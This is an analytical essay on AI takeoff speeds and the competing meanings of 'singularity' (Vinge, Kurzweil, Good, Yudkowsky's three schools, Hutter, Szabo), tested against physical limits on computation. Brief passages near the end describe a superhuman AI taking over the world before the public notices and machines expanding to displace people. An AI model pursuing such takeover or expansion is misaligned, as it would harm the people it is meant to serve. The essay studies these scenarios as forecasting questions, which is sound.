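Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that self-improvement would probably either stall or run too fast for people to follow, because only a narrow range of growth rates would look gradual to humans. He also thought that nobody could calculate its course in advance. A commenter objected that he then couldn't predict that it would take an hour or a day rather than six months. Yudkowsky replied by comparing the problem to an asteroid that must pass through a small region of space, a "keyhole", to hit the Earth later. One can estimate the size of the keyhole without knowing the asteroid's exact path. If the keyhole really is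 small, this is a reasonable argument against a takeoff at a human pace, but it doesn't help determine whether a faster one would take an hour or a microsecond.

Davidson's estimates are in months and years because his model includes the computing power that AI needs. His median of about three years between the 20% and 100% marks assumes that training an AI at the 100% mark would take 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. In a summary of the work, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he also considers a requirement of about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, which gives this period about a 40% chance of lasting less than a year and about a 70% chance of lasting less than three. His estimate of less than a year from the 100% mark to superintelligence assumes that people don't choose to go slower.

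A smooth takeoff can also be quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a review of Davidson's report, compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but far too steep to ski down safely. Much of the disagreement about slow takeoff concerns the shape of the curve more than its total length. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives Christiano's definition, under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could still end in a very rapid final phase, which the definition neither supports nor excludes.

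*Situational Awareness* forecasts a decade of progress in a year once AI does the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That figure covers technology in general, including new weapons, so much of the progress would depend on experiments and manufacturing.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) has one of the longest timetables. In its scenario, AI systems begin to improve themselves between 2028 and 2032 but learn slowly. They make robots generally useful within two or three years, and by 2034 to 2039 robot-run industry can build as much computing capacity as human industry. If this industry doubles every year, it multiplies the supply of computing a thousandfold in another decade, by 2044 to 2050. Building each new model then takes a thousandth of the time,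 so discoveries in algorithms that would have taken centuries take months. Takeoff in this scenario is rapid once it starts, but it probably doesn't start until the 2040s.

The timetable depends heavily on the assumption that AI can't take off without algorithms that would otherwise take centuries to find. If researchers found them in the 2030s, the software part of the takeoff could begin before the robots had built the extra computers. It would then have to run on far less hardware, so training runs would take correspondingly longer.

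## What "singularity" means and how the answer changes with it

If robots built most of the world's computers and AI then took off over a few years in the 2040s, writers would disagree about whether to call it a singularity, because they use the word for different things. Limits on time and computation rule out only some of those things.

### What people have meant by it

An early use of the word appears in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir by von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalls a conversation between them about how technology and people's way of life kept changing faster, which gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam doesn't say which of them used the word, and he doesn't mention intelligent machines or a timescale.

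"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. As *x* approaches zero, the size of 1/*x* grows without limit. Near an essential singularity, a function instead comes arbitrarily close to every possible value within any region around the point, however small. Ulam doesn't say whether the speakers meant the term this way. If they did, it suits a future that nobody can foresee better than one in which something becomes infinite.

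*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". For Vinge, its essence is intelligence greater than ours, whereas he thinks von Neumann had normal progress in mind. Such intelligence could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads, and Vinge expects superhuman minds to bring an equally radical change.

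He expects the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution but doesn't settle on a duration. He wonders what will happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and mentions a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours.

Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the 21st century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He accepts that growth rates will "still be finite", and says history will seem to rupture only to people who haven't enhanced themselves.

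Chalmers and many others use "singularity" as another name for Good's intelligence explosion. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He gave a rough date for the start of the explosion but did not say how long it would last.

The strictest definition comes from mathematics. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) defines a singularity as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time.

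### Yudkowsky's three schools

In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) sorts most discussion of the singularity into three schools, which are accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He gives each school a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

He associates accelerating change with Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

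Yudkowsky calls Vinge's idea of the singularity the "event horizon." Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because only someone at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind could know what it would do. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess as well as it did. But the example also shows a weakness in the strong claim, since an ordinary player who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict who will win.

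The core claim about the intelligence explosion is that cleverer minds create still cleverer ones, in what is known as Good's feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so that intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky thinks that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who uses Moore's law to predict the world of 2099 assumes that progress will stay on its old curve after machines become more intelligent than people. The strong event-horizon claim is that no one can make such a prediction, and the strong explosion claim implies that progress will leave the curve. These two claims also conflict with each other, because "intelligence will surge" is itself a prediction about what superhuman minds will do,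 though Yudkowsky doesn't spell this out.

Yudkowsky's essay also describes progress dropping to the timescale of transistors, which he contrasts with human neurons. The Alignment Forum's page uses the same phrase to describe a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky seems to mean that the speed of the machines doing the research would set the pace, which is a weaker claim than a takeoff lasting nanoseconds.

A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, which explains the word using the same three schools, points out that many versions of the singularity combine these schools. Kurzweil, for example, gives AI a major role and also discusses the difficulty of prediction. Another comment there notes that Vinge's 1993 essay never mentions event horizons or black holes. Ten years earlier, in *Omni* magazine, Vinge had compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole. The centre is a better comparison than the event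 horizon, since known physics works at the horizon and breaks down only near the centre. The Kurzweil Library's *What is the Singularity?* (2001) likewise traces Vinge's term to a mathematical singularity, where existing models stop being valid.

Yudkowsky mentions another definition, from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. They defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objects that this is only a definition, with no argument for why such a moment would matter.

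### Which meanings the limits refute

The table considers two possible limits, a minimum length for each round of improvement and a ceiling on total computation.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Does a minimum round refute it? | Does a ceiling refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite change in a finite time | Yes | Yes, for any quantity that the ceiling bounds |
| A future that people can't foresee (Vinge) | Only if rounds are slow by human standards | Only if the ceiling is near human level |
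| A period of very rapid change (Kurzweil) | No | No, though it may rule out some of his figures |
| An intelligence explosion (Good) | No | Only if the ceiling is near human level |
| The time of fastest progress (Extropians) | No | No, it makes such a time more likely |

The infinite version fails because, as Ord proved, growth can't become infinite by a fixed date if each round takes some minimum time. Hutter, who starts from the mathematical definition, accepts that physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. But if machines turned the whole Earth into the best computer that physics allows, he would consider even that finite result a reasonable approximation to a true singularity.

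Hutter suggests that if growth stopped well before that point, it might look more like the earlier jumps in economic growth that Hanson describes. Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. A similar jump caused by superhuman AI might shorten the doubling time to a month or a week.

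Vinge's version requires only that change be fast by human standards. If no round could take less than four and a half days, about 80 rounds would still fit into a year. People would have less than a week to understand each generation of AI before the next one replaced it. If each round took ten years, they might keep up, although a mind much cleverer than theirs could still surprise them.

Vinge distinguishes speed from quality much as Bostrom does, using the terms "weak" and "strong superhumanity". He doubts that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thought. A limit on processing speed directly restricts weak superhumanity, but a strongly superhuman mind could make the future unforeseeable even if it thought at human speed.

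Vinge described how a ceiling might prevent the singularity. Some researchers in 1992 suspected that single neurons did far more computation than most people believed, which might have left computers ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, Vinge thought, hardware progress might level off before any machine "woke up", because engineers couldn't handle ever more complicated designs. The world would get a golden age of powerful but mindless devices, and then progress would end. The laws of physics don't set a ceiling below human intelligence, since the human brain runs on about 20 watts.

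Physical limits count against the claim that the future after a singularity is absolutely unpredictable. If the speed of light and Landauer's limit hold, they also apply to a superintelligence, so we can already name some things it couldn't do. Bostrom, commenting on Vinge's idea in the 1990s, objected more broadly that if nobody could know anything about the world after a singularity, there would be no reason to try to make it go well. He thought we could make some predictions, for instance that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

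Kurzweil's acceleration does not require a sudden event. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, the rate in 2100 will be about a thousand times the rate in 2000, and a year's progress at the 2000 rate will take less than nine hours. That progress is the total from many projects running at once, so no single project has to finish in nine hours.

A ceiling is more of a problem for Kurzweil's numbers than for his definition. He expects the nonbiological part of our intelligence to become trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century. Suppose this means 10<sup>24</sup> times the computation of one brain, at 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second. At the earlier ceiling of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule, irreversible machines would need about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> watts, roughly 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches the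 Earth. Reversible computers, better software or solar collectors in space might avoid the problem. Even if none of them did, human life could still change irreversibly this century, as his definition requires.

Good's explosion could also happen in slow rounds. According to *What are the differences between a singularity*, Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" even though he predicts a slow takeoff. The early rounds could hardly be quick in what Forethought calls a "full-stack" explosion, because that depends on chip production as well as software and chip technology.

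How much a ceiling on computation matters also depends on what "intelligence" means. Muehlhauser (2012) adopts Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, where optimisation power is how effectively an agent brings about the outcomes it prefers. By this definition, a machine that doubles its optimisation power by using twice as much hardware is no more intelligent, but one that doubles it with a better method on the same hardware is twice as intelligent. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen without any increase in computing power, and would end when better methods ran out.

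Under the Extropian definition, the singularity is the point when progress is fastest. If progress starts slowly, speeds up and eventually levels off near a ceiling, it must be fastest somewhere in between. A physical limit on progress would therefore be a reason to expect a singularity in this sense.

### Years, weeks or hours

The argument over Landauer's limit as a "firebreak" was partly about the word "explosion". Noosphere89 ruled out an intelligence explosion because they expected AI's rise to take years. They favored what Yudkowsky's essay calls accelerating change, and thought that Kurzweil's singularity had already happened in a sense but that its effects would take until the end of the century to appear.

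The main critic replied that nobody had explained why a change should count only if it was over almost at once. Earlier transitions in human history took centuries or millennia. If an AI needed hours instead of seconds, the change would still be far faster, and people still couldn't see past it or plan for it. The critic also mocked the idea that an intelligence explosion would need a different name if it took a week instead of a day.

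The two agreed on much of the physics, including the difference between reversible and irreversible computers, and Noosphere89 told the critic that "you and me actually agree here". Noosphere89 also thought that a superhuman AI could take over the world within several years, perhaps before the public realised. They still disagreed about whether better software could make an AI much more intelligent without more energy. Even if they had settled that question and agreed on a three-year takeoff, the critic would have called it an explosion, while Noosphere89 would have cited it as evidence against one.

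The critic is right about the word as Good and Vinge used it, since neither set a maximum duration. Noosphere89 has a better case against Yudkowsky's strong claim, which does concern pace. Another participant in the discussion avoided the problem by suggesting that, for safety, the important threshold is when AI no longer needs human researchers to improve itself. People could agree on when an AI had crossed that threshold without agreeing on how fast an explosion must be.

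Loosemore and Goertzel try to answer the question in their IEET article. They start the clock when a sufficiently capable AI begins work at an AI research laboratory, so they don't count the years spent building it. They call human-level general intelligence 1H and are mainly interested in a rise to 100H or 1,000H. At 1,000H, they write, AI scientists could go from school physics to inventing relativity in a day. That is slightly optimistic if the factor of 1,000 is all speed. Einstein took about nine years from leaving school in 1896 to publishing special relativity, so the same work would take a little over three days.

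They are much less definite about the speed of the rise. They would accept even a century, because they say intelligent beings would be creating beings more intelligent than themselves, while people today can only produce babies of 1H. A thousandfold increase over a century means doubling about every ten years.

Loosemore and Goertzel consider two faster cases. If the first such AI needed an expensive supercomputer and its owners moved slowly, doubling its intelligence might take five years. If it ran on ordinary hardware with open-source software, a doubling might take two months. At a constant rate, going from 1H to 1,000H would take about 50 years in the first case and 20 months in the second. They see only a fairly minor difference between the underlying processes, but accept that governments, companies and individuals would have much more time to adapt in the first case.

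Their criterion is useful because it separates the size of the change from its speed. But nobody can measure 100H because, as they admit, no precise measure of general intelligence extends beyond humans. Instead, they describe a system as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice or cockroaches.

### Szabo's objections to the word

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital contracts, has argued that "the Singularity" is an incoherent idea. He accepts that computers help to improve computers and that growth could be faster than exponential for a time, but he argues that this growth must eventually slow because computing is limited by the number of particles people can reach. Even if people expanded in all directions at the speed of light, the volume within reach would grow only as the cube of time, so it would increase eightfold between year 100 and year 200.

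Szabo asks why anyone would use a word for a single point to describe what the roboticist Rodney Brooks calls "a period". The criticism is fair if the name suggests an infinity, but it is weak against Kurzweil, who had already defined the singularity as a period with finite growth rates. One of Szabo's readers pointed out that Lloyd's limits leave room for many more doublings of computing power.

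Szabo also objects to defining the singularity by unpredictability. By that definition, he writes, the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", as is much of the weather. The same reader replied that we can predict a good deal about both. Nobody knows tomorrow's share prices, but investors have reasonable estimates of long-run returns and of how much prices tend to vary. Climate scientists' estimates of warming differ by only a few degrees. By contrast, we might not be able to predict whether people would still exist after Vinge's singularity.

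Szabo also thinks big surprises are nothing new. Few people in the 1440s foresaw a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. These changes developed over time, and he doesn't think "singularity" meaningfully describes them. Another reader suggested that the future now becomes baffling sooner, since a person moved from 1600 to 1650 would be less surprised than one moved from 1960 to 2010. Szabo conceded that society as a whole may still be speeding up, but noted that some technologies, such as transport, have slowed since the 1970s.

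The examples show that unpredictability is a matter of degree. This weakens the claim that there is a sharp boundary beyond which nobody can predict anything, but some change could still make the future much harder to predict. Whether superhuman AI would cause such a change depends on what it could do and how quickly.

Szabo doubts that it would, because he expects specialised machines to outperform any general intelligence, much as specialised workers outperform generalists in a modern economy. Machines would then take over one task at a time, as calculators took over arithmetic, and no single moment would stand out. Physical limits can't settle whether he is right, because his prediction is about the kind of AI people will build.

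### Inside and outside a speed explosion

An explosion could also look different to different observers. Hutter imagines a virtual world inhabited by intelligent software, which might begin as copies of human minds. He calls the inhabitants insiders and the ordinary people watching from the real world outsiders.

Suppose the computer gets faster, and the inhabitants and their virtual surroundings speed up with it. They would notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts would all keep the same relative pace. They could discover the change only by looking at the real world, which would seem to slow down. If their speed went to infinity by some date, an endless future inside would fit into a finite time outside. If their speed had a finite maximum, they would get a long future, such as a million years inside for each year outside.

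The outsiders see everything speed up. For a while, they can record events and play them back slowly, but they fall further behind. If the virtual world runs a thousand times as fast as the real one, a recording made over one real day takes 2.7 years to watch at a normal pace. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up, and the outsiders can measure only things like the computer's heat. Even a complete record might be unintelligible to them, because the data in an efficient machine may well be compressed, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from random noise.

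So there could be an explosion in speed that insiders don't feel and outsiders can't recognise as intelligence. Hutter points out that there could be no intelligence explosion in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because a perfect player could become faster but not better.

Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg proposed a general measure of intelligence based on how well an agent achieves its goals in a wide range of environments. The measure runs from zero to one, so intelligence can't become infinite on this scale. Hutter doubts that people are already near the top, but he can't rule it out. He adds that a tiny advantage near the top might still decide which of two competing agents survives.

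The result also depends on what speeds up. If only the inhabitants get faster, they have more time to think about each observation but receive less new information per hour of thought. The reverse is true if only their surroundings get faster. If the extra computing power is used to add inhabitants, no individual gets faster. A larger society might still produce inventions more quickly, though Hutter sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

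Insiders would notice nothing only if their world were almost entirely simulated. AI researchers who needed new chips would still have to wait for real factories. People outside would notice any explosion that needed more land and energy. Hutter calls this an outward explosion, in which machines turn more and more matter into computers. People would have to compete with the machines for resources and would probably have to flee. He writes that they could not escape if the expansion approached the speed of light.
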